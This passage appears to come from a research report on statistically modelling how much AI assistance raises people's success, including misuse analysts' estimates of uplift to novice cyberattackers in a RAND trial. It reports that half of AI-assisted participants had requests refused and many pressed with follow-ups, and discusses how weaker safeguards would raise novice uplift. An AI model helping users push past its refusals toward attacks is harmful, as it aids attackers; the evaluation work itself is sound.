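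In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas reported a test of whether a person's benefit from AI changes with the difficulty of the question. Allowing for this made prediction slightly worse (a difference of −1.7 in the same measure). The test had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from the additive model as small as 16% of the additive effect. They also checked whether results varied more than the additive model allows, as they would if particular people worked especially well with the AI on particular questions, and found that the results varied less.

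Within these questions, a person's shift in log odds looks much the same whether the question is easy or hard. This supports adding and subtracting on the log-odds scale, as the additive rule does. But it tests the interaction between user and question difficulty, while γ describes the interaction between user skill and AI access. A constant shift across questions is compatible with any value of γ, because γθ is the same for every question a given person answers.

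Riedl and Weidmann also describe AI as an amplifier on difficult tasks, which is compatible with a constant shift on the log-odds scale. Riedl and Rosas report that people went from a wrong answer alone to a right one with AI on 17-19% of the easiest questions and 31-38% of the hardest. A constant shift of 1.46 produces the same pattern. It adds 14 percentage points for someone who would succeed 80% of the time alone and 34 points for someone at 40%, but only 6 for someone at 2%. Applying the shift to novices whose unaided chance is close to zero is an extrapolation, because even the hardest ChatBench questions had four options and a pure guess succeeded a quarter of the time.

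### Questions the AI could not solve, and perspective-taking

High κ does not seem to come simply from copying the AI's answers. Copying can't help on questions that the AI gets wrong, so Riedl and Weidmann looked at those separately. On questions that the AI could not solve alone, Riedl and Rosas report an improvement of 0.80 in log odds over people's solo results (interval 0.59 to 1.01), which would take someone from 30% to 49%. The people who gained most on these questions were largely the same people who gained most on questions the AI could solve, with a correlation of 0.80. If copying explained the gains, there would be little correlation between the two.

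Whether an AI "could not solve" a question alone depends on how it is tested. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did far better on mathematics when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to reply with a single letter, so a question it fails in one format may be easy in the other. They also looked at questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time, even when it could write freely, but that users answered correctly with its help. In nearly half of those conversations, the AI had supplied the right answer. Some of the gain on "unsolvable" questions therefore comes from users who prompted the model better than the benchmark did. This is still a human contribution, but it should concern misuse analysts because an AI-alone test can miss things the model will do for a skilled user.

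The evidence for δ comes from perspective-taking (also called theory of mind), the ability to work out what someone else knows and adjust to it. Riedl and Weidmann found that it predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone. A person's perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment, and the AI's replies were better when they showed more of it. Someone with this skill might tell the chatbot that they are a beginner, or point out that it has misunderstood the question.

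The perspective-taking scores may come from the same conversations as the outcomes they are used to predict. *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells assessments of this kind of skill, describes the scores as drawn from participants' own messages to the AI, and the moment-to-moment result fits that description. If so, a user who states the problem fully will score higher on perspective-taking and also get a better reply, even if the real cause is that they understood the problem or were trying harder at that moment. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that nobody has yet manipulated perspective-taking in people to see whether their results change. They also report that AI access brings no benefit when perspective-taking is zero, but the interval around that estimate runs from −0.84 to 0.70. If these are log odds, the interval covers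 both serious harm and a doubling of the odds.

### Evidence from other experiments

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) avoids that circularity by measuring perspective-taking with a questionnaire before the task. In this pilot study, 78 adults worked in 26 teams of three but entered individual forecasts of real events. Fourteen of the teams could consult an AI model. Among people with AI, better perspective-taking correlated with lower error (−0.32), while general cognitive ability had little correlation with error (−0.10). Among people without AI, the correlation between cognitive ability and error was much stronger (about −0.45).

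If cognitive ability is a fair stand-in for solo skill, that pattern suggests a strongly negative γ. But with 42 people in the AI group, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.16, so the true correlations behind −0.32 and −0.10 could easily be equal. Perspective-taking also predicted accuracy without AI, with a correlation of about −0.45, which contradicts Riedl and Weidmann's finding that it matters only with AI. This may be because people without a chatbot still had two teammates to understand.

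In Ming's study, people with the same AI tools performed very differently. Scores are squared errors, so lower is better, and answering "50%" every time scores 25. People without AI averaged 14.7, and the AI models alone averaged 5.5. Ming sorted the AI users afterwards by how they had worked. Those who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4. Nine people who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than answering "50%" every time. Another nine, who went back and forth with the model and questioned it, scored 3.8, close to the benchmark prediction market's 3.5. Together, the three groups averaged 13.6, barely better than people without AI. The groups are tiny, and sorting people afterwards can exaggerate differences, but the results show that average uplift can be near zero even when some users gain a great deal.

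*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models existed. The relevant comparison for uplift is with people working alone. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, and by 0.74 where the AI was the stronger partner. However, people with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

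Two tasks from one experiment in that meta-analysis show how weakly the two comparisons are related. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. With its help, people went from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews, which was still worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, they went from 81% to 90%, which was better than either alone. Only the bird task counts as synergy, yet the shifts in log odds are similar, about 0.6 for the reviews and 0.75 for the birds. A finding of "no synergy" is therefore weak evidence that AI would give attackers little help.

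*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026, revised from a December 2025 reply) argues that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included such feedback. People and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations with feedback and fell short by 0.17 without it, but neither figure is clearly different from zero. Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative because no experiment varied only the feedback.

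The argument applies to κ as well. ChatBench participants had nine questions to get used to a chatbot, so their κ probably reflects their skill in the first hour of use. Someone planning an attack could practise for months. Hacking provides fast feedback, since a computer often shows within seconds whether a step worked. In laboratory work, a failure may take days to become apparent, with little indication of its cause.

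### Longer tasks

ChatBench questions take minutes, come fully worded and list the right answer among four options. A real attack may take weeks, and the attacker has to decide what to ask. The AI may also refuse to help with an attack, which is not a problem with questions such as school algebra. The two models in ChatBench are now far behind the frontier. A current model would make few mistakes on such questions for users to catch, so differences in κ on them would come mostly from how well people ask.

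κ could matter more in long tasks. If a task takes ten exchanges with the AI and each has to go right, a user who succeeds at 95% of exchanges will finish 60% of such tasks, and one who succeeds at 85% will finish 20%. Being able to go back and fix errors would narrow that gap, but skill at noticing errors is itself part of κ.

Studies of longer work are scarce and so far don't test the trait directly. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) fits an IRT-type model to real coding sessions. The model calculates the log odds of success as a weighted sum of the user's behaviour traits minus a weighted sum of the task's properties. The paper splits the data by user, so the model has to predict results for people it has not seen, as a misuse analyst would need it to. But the model's ability term describes only behaviour with the AI, so it can't distinguish a good programmer from someone who is good at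 working with AI.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied a demanding professional task, checking whether published research can be reproduced. AI assistance gave human teams no measurable advantage, and the assisted teams caught fewer major errors. A trait that raises results on short exam questions may help experts little with such work, at least with the models these teams used.

### Attackers with an unknown κ

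Nobody appears to have measured κ in attackers, or in people chosen to resemble them. If it varies among them, leaving it out biases forecasts in a predictable direction. In the illustrative calculation below, the average shift from AI is 1.5 log odds in both columns. In one column every user gains 1.5, and in the other column half the users gain nothing and half gain 3.

| Starting point | Without AI | Everyone gains 1.5 | Half gain 0, half gain 3 |
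|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard for the user (h − b = −6) | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Hard (h − b = −3) | 4.7% | 18% | 27% |
| Easy (h − b = 2) | 88% | 97% | 94% |

On hard tasks, variation in κ raises the average success rate, because people who are good with AI gain more than the others lose. On the hardest task, it more than doubles the rate. A randomised trial would correctly measure the average for the task it tested, whatever the spread in κ, but applying the result to other tasks while ignoring that spread leads to errors. An analyst who saw 27% on the hard task and fitted a single shift for everyone would predict 1.8% on the very hard task, when the true figure is 2.5%.

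Attackers are also unlikely to be a random sample in their skill at working with AI. People who find that an AI helps them have more reason to carry on, and a criminal group can give the AI work to whichever member is best at it. If half of all people are good with AI, a group of five will include at least one such person 97% of the time. Results from trial participants who each work alone would then understate what the group can do, even if the participants match its members in skill without AI.

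Trials could measure κ with little extra effort by giving participants a set of harmless questions before the main task, some to answer alone and some with the AI. Nine questions with the AI, as in ChatBench, would be too few. For someone who gets about 80% right, the standard error would be roughly 0.8 log odds, more than half the average gain from GPT-4o. Forty questions would halve the standard error.

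## What data can tell model ability from user skill

Some parameters of a joint response model would stay unknown however many people took part in a trial. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data from a given study design would fix its value. If two different values predict exactly the same results, no result can favour one over the other, and recruiting more people doesn't help. The parameters at issue here are those of the additive rule with a skill-by-access interaction:

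log odds with AI = h − b + g + λa + γh

### Zeros, units and shared tasks

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because the zero and unit of model ability are conventions, like the zero of the skill scale. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual choice, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The unit matters for reading λ, which is the log odds gained per unit of the chosen ability measure. Stanford AIMS Lab compares ability scales to degrees Celsius, because differences are meaningful but no model is "twice as able" as another.

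Setting the scale by convention doesn't make two groups comparable if they never attempted the same tasks. Suppose novices solve half of one set of tasks and experts solve half of another. These results fit perfectly whether the experts are three units more skilled and their tasks three units harder, or the groups and the tasks are equal. If both groups also attempt a few tasks in common, the gap in their log odds of success on those tasks estimates the gap in skill, which places all the other tasks on the same scale.

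Comparing people with models requires the same kind of link. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* describes a precedent, a 2024 model by Gor and colleagues fitted jointly to the right and wrong answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems. The additive rule doesn't need a common scale for h and a, because g and λ convert one into the other. The either-suffices rule does need one, because it uses the AI's success rate on the same tasks that people attempt.

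### The full design and its missing cells

An ideal study would give the same tasks to people of several skill levels, both alone and with each AI model, and to each model alone. The table shows the log odds such a study would find on one task with b = 0 if the formula above held exactly. The values g = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and γ = −0.2 are invented.

| | No AI | Weak model (a = 0) | Middling model (a = 2) | Strong model (a = 4) |
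|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Novices (h = −2) | −2 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Intermediate users (h = 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Experts (h = 2) | 2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Each parameter comes from a comparison between cells. Each step to the next model raises model ability by two units and adds 1 to the log odds in every row of people, so λ is 0.5. The gap between novices and intermediate users is 2 without AI and 1.6 with any of the models, so γ is 1.6/2 − 1, or −0.2. The intermediate users' gain from the weak model is g, because h and a are both zero there. The top row gives a. With three levels of skill and three models, the table has more cells than the estimates need, and the extra cells can test the formula. If novices and experts benefited differently from model ability, the steps between models would differ between their rows.

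Some cells are much more expensive to fill than others. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of AI alone measure something different from tests of people working with AI, and describes the AI-alone tests as fast and cheap and the tests with people as slow and expensive. An evaluator can fill the top row with results from dozens of models on hundreds of tasks, but will probably have to leave some of the human cells empty.

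Without the "No AI" column, a study can compare models but can't estimate uplift. In the formula, g then appears only combined with b, so the data can't distinguish an easy task from a valuable assistant. For tasks too hard for anyone to attempt alone, Riedl and Rosas suggest rating people's skill on other tasks and forming teams at random, ideally more than once. This would show how results depend on the user and the model, but estimating uplift would still require assuming that the unaided success rate is zero.

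A study that tests only one model can estimate the sum g + λa, but not g and λ separately, however many people take part. Suppose a model with a = 2 adds 1.5 to everyone's log odds of success (γ = 0). That result fits λ = 0.2 with g = 1.1, λ = 0.5 with g = 0.5, and λ = 1 with g = −0.5. For a novice who succeeds 4.7% of the time unaided, these three pairs predict success rates of 25%, 38% and 62% with a next model whose ability is 4.

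Testing two models gives a slope, but that slope may also reflect differences in their interfaces, tools and refusal rates. If participants can use whichever models they like, comparing them with the unaided group measures the gain from access to everything on the market at the time, which is useful for judging present risk but gives no λ. Comparing participants by the model they chose gives a biased λ if people who are good with AI pick better models. Suppose model ability made no difference, but people 0.5 log odds better than average with AI chose a strong model and people 0.5 log odds worse chose one two units weaker. The estimated λ would be 0.5 instead of 0. Assigning models at random removes this bias.

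Even with random assignment, a person's general skill with AI can't be separated from a knack for one particular model if each person works with only one model. In that case, only the sum of the personal term δ and any effect specific to that pairing can be estimated. Riedl and Rosas accept that the pairing term is not identifiable with a single AI partner. Every ChatBench participant used only one chatbot, so part of what looks like collaborative ability may be a knack for that chatbot and might not carry over to the next release. Separating the two requires each person to do several tasks with each of at least two models.

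A study with novices alone can't estimate γ for a similar reason. The novices in the table gain 1.9 from the middling model. This could be a gain of 1.5 for an intermediate user plus 0.4 because novices benefit more, or it could be a gain of 1.9 for everyone. If experts succeed at a task 12% of the time unaided, they would succeed 29% of the time with the model under the first explanation and 48% under the second. Novices differ in skill, so in principle their results contain some information about γ. But a study of people with a quarter of the spread in skill needs sixteen times as many of them to estimate γ equally precisely.

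### Tasks that nearly everyone fails or passes

A single pass-or-fail answer gives p(1 − p) units of information about a person's log odds of success, where p is their chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so it takes about 25 answers at 1% or 99% to give as much information as one at 50%. In a trial with 50 people in each arm, where AI access raises the log odds of success by 1.5, the precision of the estimate depends heavily on the unaided success rate. If that rate is 50%, the standard error of the estimated shift is about 0.46, and the trial will very likely detect the shift. If the rate is 1%, the standard error is about 1.6, which is larger than the shift itself, and there is a 60% chance that nobody in the unaided arm succeeds.

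Chen and colleagues describe the remedy used in educational testing, a computerised test that picks each question to suit the test-taker's estimated ability. In an uplift trial, the task has to suit the person both with and without AI. For a shift of 1.5, that is again a task the person would complete about a third of the time unaided. Experts will need much harder tasks than novices to meet this condition, so a trial of both groups needs two overlapping sets of tasks, with the hardest novice tasks also serving as the easiest expert tasks. An analyst will usually learn little about one of the groups from a single task that is realistic for an attacker and hard enough that success would be worrying.

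### When a task is easier for models than for people

All of this assumes that each task has a single difficulty. That assumption fails when a task shows what psychometricians call differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that two groups have different chances of success even when their members are equally able. Test designers check for DIF to find problems such as a mathematics question whose wording confuses second-language readers. Considerable DIF is likely between people and language models, but it is surprisingly hard to identify.

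*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) states that when any task might favour one group, task effects and the difference in ability between the groups are impossible to disentangle. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show why with an example of five tasks and two groups, which here can stand for people and models. Three tasks are equally hard for both groups. The fourth is easier for models by 0.6 log odds and the fifth by 0.8. An analyst who doesn't know this might use the fifth task as the anchor, meaning the task assumed to be equally hard for both groups. The analyst would then conclude that the models are 0.8 more able than they are, and that the first three tasks are 0.8 harder for models than for people. This account predicts exactly the same results as the true one.

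Comparisons between tasks are the same on either account. Moving from the first task to the fifth helps models by 0.8 more than it helps people. Choosing between the accounts requires an assumption. One option is to choose the account with the smallest total task effects, which recovers the truth in this example because most of the tasks work the same way for both groups. Assuming this may be reasonable for two groups of students, but it is much harder to justify for students and chatbots.

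*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with people who took a 22-question school chemistry test (931 students) or a 40-question section of a university entrance exam (more than 4,800 people). Each chatbot took both tests 20 times. The researchers looked for questions on which chatbots and students performed differently despite having the same score on the rest of the test. Their main method, logistic regression, flagged 10 questions on each test. To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. This produced no flags on the entrance exam. It produced frequent false alarms on the chemistry test, but these came from three poor questions, only one of which was among the 10 flagged earlier.

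Differences in how hard a question is for students and for chatbots can be very large. On a question about the conservation of matter, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot runs were right. On a question about gas volumes, where the answer depended on a remark in the wording, 78% of students and 37% of chatbot runs were right. In log odds, the first question was 3.9 easier for the chatbots than for the students, and the second was 1.8 harder. The relative difference of 5.7 between the two questions doesn't depend on any anchor, but it is rough because the runs mix older and newer models. It is several times the average uplift Riedl and Weidmann found on exam questions.

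The number of flags in each direction is less informative. On the chemistry test, four flagged questions favoured the chatbots and six favoured the students. But the matching score serves as an anchor, as Wallin and Huang point out, so the method assumes that the rest of the test is equally hard for both groups on average. It will therefore tend to flag some questions on each side, whatever the true differences between the groups. Twenty runs of one chatbot are also not equivalent to twenty independent test-takers. Two chemistry experts who reviewed the flagged questions thought that the chatbots did well where fixed rules applied and badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations, though this may no longer be true of newer models.

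A joint model can allow for this by giving each task two difficulties, b_person and b_AI:

log odds with AI = h − b_person + g + λ(a − b_AI) + γh

The gain is now larger on tasks that models find easy. AI-alone runs are a cheap way to estimate b_AI, so there is little reason to leave it out. It is unclear how much including it would help, because in ChatBench the AI's accuracy on a question was only weakly related to how much people gained from using the AI on that question.

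Ignoring differences between tasks can also produce a false γ. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) describes this problem in drug trials. A drug can falsely appear to work better for more severely ill patients if it acts more strongly on symptoms that few patients report, or for less severely ill patients if it acts more strongly on common ones. The same could happen with AI if, for example, it adds 1 log odds for everyone on an easy task (b = −2) and 2 on a hard one (b = 2). Novices with h = −2 have some chance at the easy task and almost none at the hard one, so their results mostly reflect the smaller gain. Experts with h = 2 nearly always pass the easy task even without AI, so their results mostly reflect the larger gain. Fitting one shift per group gives about 1.3 for novices and 2.0 for experts, although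 skill didn't affect the gain on either task. Estimating the gain separately for each task avoids this.

### Capability indices as a measure of a

An analyst who wants λ needs a value of a for every model, including future ones. The obvious source is a general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses the same kind of linking as above. Few models have scores on every benchmark, but many have scores on several, and those shared results connect old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones. The formula in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is the two-parameter IRT model, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

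If a trial found a shift of 1 log odds with the first of these models and 2 with the second, λ would be 0.05 per ECI point, and a future model at 170 would shift the log odds by 3. But the ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model's score may not reflect its hacking ability. If the future model were as good at hacking as a typical model at 180, the shift would be 3.5. A novice whose skill is 4 log odds below the task's difficulty would then succeed 38% of the time instead of 27%.

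Such gaps occur. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber security benchmarks into a separate index and put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Most of those benchmarks measured how well a model constructs exploits, which is one part of an attack. Epoch AI now maintains a Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cyber security benchmarks to the pool. Epoch AI scales each of its specialised indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so a ten-point gain on one may not represent the same progress as a ten-point gain on another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that trend.

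General indices work as well as they do because benchmark scores correlate strongly across subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* suggests one possible reason: companies make sure each release improves in many areas by working on each fairly separately. If so, the correlation reflects what companies choose to work on, and it could fail for skills that nobody trains or that developers deliberately hold back, which may include several kinds of hazardous laboratory knowledge.

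A poorly matched index also tends to make λ look too small, because random error in a pulls the estimated slope towards zero. When the error varies as much as true ability does among the models tested, it halves the estimate of λ. A trial that compares three models of similar strength is especially prone to this bias. It is safer to test each model alone on tasks close to those in the trial, and to use the general index mainly to fill gaps.

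Putting people on such an index is harder still. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to place nine human groups, from average adults to committees of experts, on the same scale as the models. Most people solve certain visual puzzles almost perfectly but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. A single ability score per test-taker can't produce both patterns, so the lab gave each test-taker four.

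### How many people an interaction takes

Even a well-designed trial will struggle to estimate γ. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives the derivation for a balanced two-by-two trial. N people take part, half of them novices and half experts, and half of each group receive AI access. Individual results vary around their group's average with standard deviation σ. The average gain is the difference between two averages of N/2 people each, so

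standard error of the average gain = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the experts' gain minus the novices' gain. It combines four averages of N/4 people each, so

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction, meaning the difference between experts' and novices' gains, is twice that of the average gain. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, detecting an interaction as large as the average gain takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. If experts gain 25 percentage points and novices 15, the average gain is 20 points and the interaction is 10. With one pass-or-fail task per person, an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point average gain requires about 200 people. A 20-point interaction requires about 800 and a 10-point interaction about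 3,100. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives a medical example with an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations, where the required total rises from 664 people for an interaction of 0.6 to 10,624 for one of 0.15.

The factor of sixteen depends on the guess that the interaction is half the average effect. If experts gain 40 points and novices nothing, the interaction is twice the average gain, and detecting it takes no more people than detecting the average gain. But if the guess is right, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average gain has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and the estimates that reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times too large. So a "significant" finding that novices gain more is very suspect if the trial was only just large enough to detect the average gain.

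Gains in log odds are also hard to estimate when one group almost always fails. Suppose a trial splits 200 people equally into four groups, novices and experts with and without AI, on a task at which unaided novices succeed 2% of the time and unaided experts 50%. If AI raises everyone's log odds of success by 1.5, the estimated difference between the novices' and experts' gains has a 95% interval of about ±2.4. A γ of −0.3 would produce a difference of only 1.2, so the trial could not distinguish it from a γ of +0.3. Under these assumptions, detecting a γ of −0.3 reliably would take more than 1,500 people.

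Better design can reduce the number of people a trial needs. Giving each person several tasks, some with AI and some without, removes much of the noise from differences between people. The standard error of the interaction is still twice that of the average gain, though, and anything people learn from the AI may carry over to the tasks they do without it. Recruiting from the two ends of the skill range makes the difference between the groups larger. Accurate measurement of skill also helps. If a trial sorts people by job title and misplaces 15% of each group, the apparent interaction shrinks to 70% of its true size, and the trial needs about twice as many people.

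### What priors and partial pooling can repair

A Bayesian analysis can also use information from outside the trial through its prior, the distribution of plausible values it starts from. Partial pooling is a related technique that estimates each task's gain as a compromise between its own results and the average over all tasks, with more weight on the average when the task's own results are noisy. Suppose one task shows a shift of 3 with a standard error of 1, while the average over all tasks is 1.5 and true shifts vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled estimate for that task is 1.8. Pooling also gives finite estimates for tasks that everyone failed without AI, and it makes many small studies usable together when each is too small to be useful alone. However, it assumes that the tasks are similar. Pooling exam questions with laboratory work would move the laboratory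 estimate towards an average that may be irrelevant to it.

Neither technique can make up for a cell of the design that has no data. In the one-model example, where λ could be anything from 0.2 to 1, a Bayesian analysis would produce a single forecast and interval for the next model, but the forecast would come almost entirely from the prior on λ, and more participants would hardly change it.

In the four-axis index, for example, only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without strong priors the runs split between two different sets of abilities. The lab then assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. With these assumptions, predictions of left-out scores were clearly better, and all ten runs produced the same four abilities. But four of the ten still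 placed the human groups differently, mostly lower on long computer-based tasks, while fitting the scores equally well. Whether AI models had passed the average person at abstract puzzles also depended on the run.

Even with a full design, pooling can mislead if the statistical model is wrong. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tested a hierarchical IRT model that assumes the same treatment effect for everyone. The model recovered the correct effect in simulated data where everyone gained exactly 2 units of ability, but its estimates were substantially biased when individual gains varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. People's gains from AI almost certainly vary, so a joint model needs a person-specific term such as δ even if the analyst only wants the average. An easy way to test any estimate is to refit the model with a different prior or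 a different assumption about who gains what. If the estimate changes a lot, the trial contained little information about it.

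## Cyber trials: whether novices gain more than skilled users

AI narrows the gap in log odds between novices and skilled users if the skill-by-access interaction, γ, is negative, and widens it if γ is positive. The most direct evidence on cyberattacks comes from one randomised trial, which two hacking contests and a small study of novices help to interpret. None of these sources used a joint response model, so all the log-odds figures below are new calculations from their published percentages.

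### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a US research institute, to measure how much AI helps non-experts carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. From September 2025 to January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a complete attack. Half of the participants worked without AI, and the other half had access to models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

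The trial in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave participants eight hours and compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a cyber security background. Neither group consisted of expert hackers, so "skilled" here means well short of a professional attacker.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated uplift in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant. Aguirre and colleagues say the larger gain for novices may be a sign of skill levelling, in which AI helps weaker performers catch up with stronger ones, but they call the evidence limited.

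Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were also not significant. Comparing only the people who finished can be misleading, because AI access changes who finishes. Suppose three novices would need 6, 10 and 14 hours unaided, and the limit is eight hours. Only the first finishes, in 6 hours. If AI halves everyone's time, all three finish, in an average of 5 hours, so the finishers appear only 1.2 times faster even though everyone's speed doubled. The true speed-ups could therefore well differ from 2.2 and 1.4, and the size of the error would depend on how many more people in each group finished because of AI.

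### Converting 18 and 5 points into log odds

The same shift in log odds could produce both an 18-point gain for novices and a 5-point gain for technical participants, depending on what share of each group completed the chain without AI. RAND's summary of the trial gives the gains but not those starting rates, so the table shows the shift for a range of possible rates.

| Completion rate without AI | Shift if AI adds 18 points | Shift if AI adds 5 points |
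|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 2.51 | 0.35 |
| 90% | impossible | 0.75 |
| 93% | impossible | 1.31 |

A gain of 18 points is a shift of at least 0.73, whatever the starting rate. A gain of 5 points is that large a shift only if the starting rate is below about 5% or above about 90%. If technical participants started below about 5%, novices would presumably start even lower, and their shift would be much larger. So one common shift could produce both gains only if about 90% or more of the technical participants completed the chain without AI. That seems unlikely, since Sperisen and colleagues write that participants generally struggled even with AI. Taken at face value, the two gains therefore point to a negative γ.

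The size of γ is much less certain than its sign. It equals the difference between the two groups' shifts divided by the difference in their skill, measured in unaided log odds. If 20% of novices completed the chain unaided, γ would be about −0.5 if 50% of technical participants did, −0.3 if 70% did, close to zero if 90% did, and +0.1 if 93% did.

If novices start at 20% and technical participants at 50%, a γ of −0.5 would imply that AI lowers the success rate of anyone who would succeed more than 60% of the time unaided. The either-suffices rule avoids this problem because it has AI remove the same share of failures at every skill level. With novices still at 20%, an AI that removes 22.5% of failures gives them their 18 points, and it gives technical participants their 5 points if they start at about 78%. An analyst who knew the starting rates could therefore tell which simple rule fits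 the two gains better. A technical starting rate of about 91% would favour the additive rule, and one of about 78% would favour the either-suffices rule.

Even then, the estimates would be very imprecise. Suppose the two groups were the same size, with about 39 people in each combination of skill and access, and the starting rates were 20% for novices and 50% for skilled users. The 95% interval for the novices' gain would run from about −2 to 38 percentage points. The interval for γ would run from about −1.5 to +0.5, even if the analyst knew the skill gap exactly. As the earlier sample-size calculations suggest, a trial this small could detect only a very large interaction.

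### What the failed chains leave unknown

When almost everyone fails a chain, the results put an upper limit on the chance of success but provide little other information. If none of 39 people completes a chain, their true success rate could still be as high as 7%. A trial of this size would probably find at most one finisher in each group whether AI raised the success rate from 0.01% to 1%, a shift of 4.6 log odds, or left it at 1%. Researchers therefore can't use the harder chains to distinguish a very large shift from none.

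They also can't be used to estimate the difficulty, b, of those chains, except that it is well above the participants' skill. They can't be used to estimate γ either, because that requires a measurable shift in both groups. The additive rule assumes that the novices' gain on the easiest chain carries over to harder ones, but whether it does is unknown.

However, the failures are compatible with that rule. If AI raises novices' chance of success from 20% to 38% on the easiest chain, the same shift in log odds would raise it from 0.5% to 1.1% on a chain that is 4 log odds harder. All 39 novices with AI would then fail in about two-thirds of such trials. The both-needed rule would also predict failure if the harder chains required something the AI could not supply. The return to model ability, λ, is equally unclear because the reported gains combine several AI models. The results also apply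 only to the chatbots of 2025, since agents built on newer models completed all of these challenges in RAND's retest.

### Early steps and refusals

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than an equal boost at every step. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a similar effect among novices learning through hacking contests, where AI made it easier to start by giving them a structured orientation.

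In the joint model, onboarding would mean that g, the fixed gain from access, is larger for early steps than for late ones. The model would then need a separate value of g for each step in an attack pathway. If AI helps a novice get started but adds nothing to the step where most attacks fail, it will increase attempts much more than successes.

But the structure of a chain can produce the same pattern even when AI helps equally at every step. Suppose a chain has two steps, and people must pass the first to attempt the second. Without AI, half of the novices would pass both steps and the other half would pass neither. With AI, the weaker half have a 50% chance of passing each step they attempt. The share of novices who pass the first step rises from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points, while the share who pass both rises from 50% to 62.5%, a gain of 12.5 points. Among those who reach the second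 step, the pass rate falls from 100% to 83%, because AI has helped weaker people get that far. A trial could measure uplift on late steps properly by starting some randomly chosen participants partway along the chain.

Half of the participants with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, which is the right quantity for an attacker using an ordinary commercial chatbot. It probably understates the uplift from an equally capable model that refuses less often. If refusals hinder novices more than skilled users, removing the safeguards would also make γ more negative.

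There is some evidence that novices gain more than skilled users. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people at a 24-hour university hacking contest, who all had access to an AI assistant. In the chat logs, 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred among people with little experience using AI for security work. Autonomous agents attempting the same challenges did not have these problems, so Tang and colleagues suspect that poorly worded requests caused many of the refusals.

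### Security skill and AI skill in a live contest

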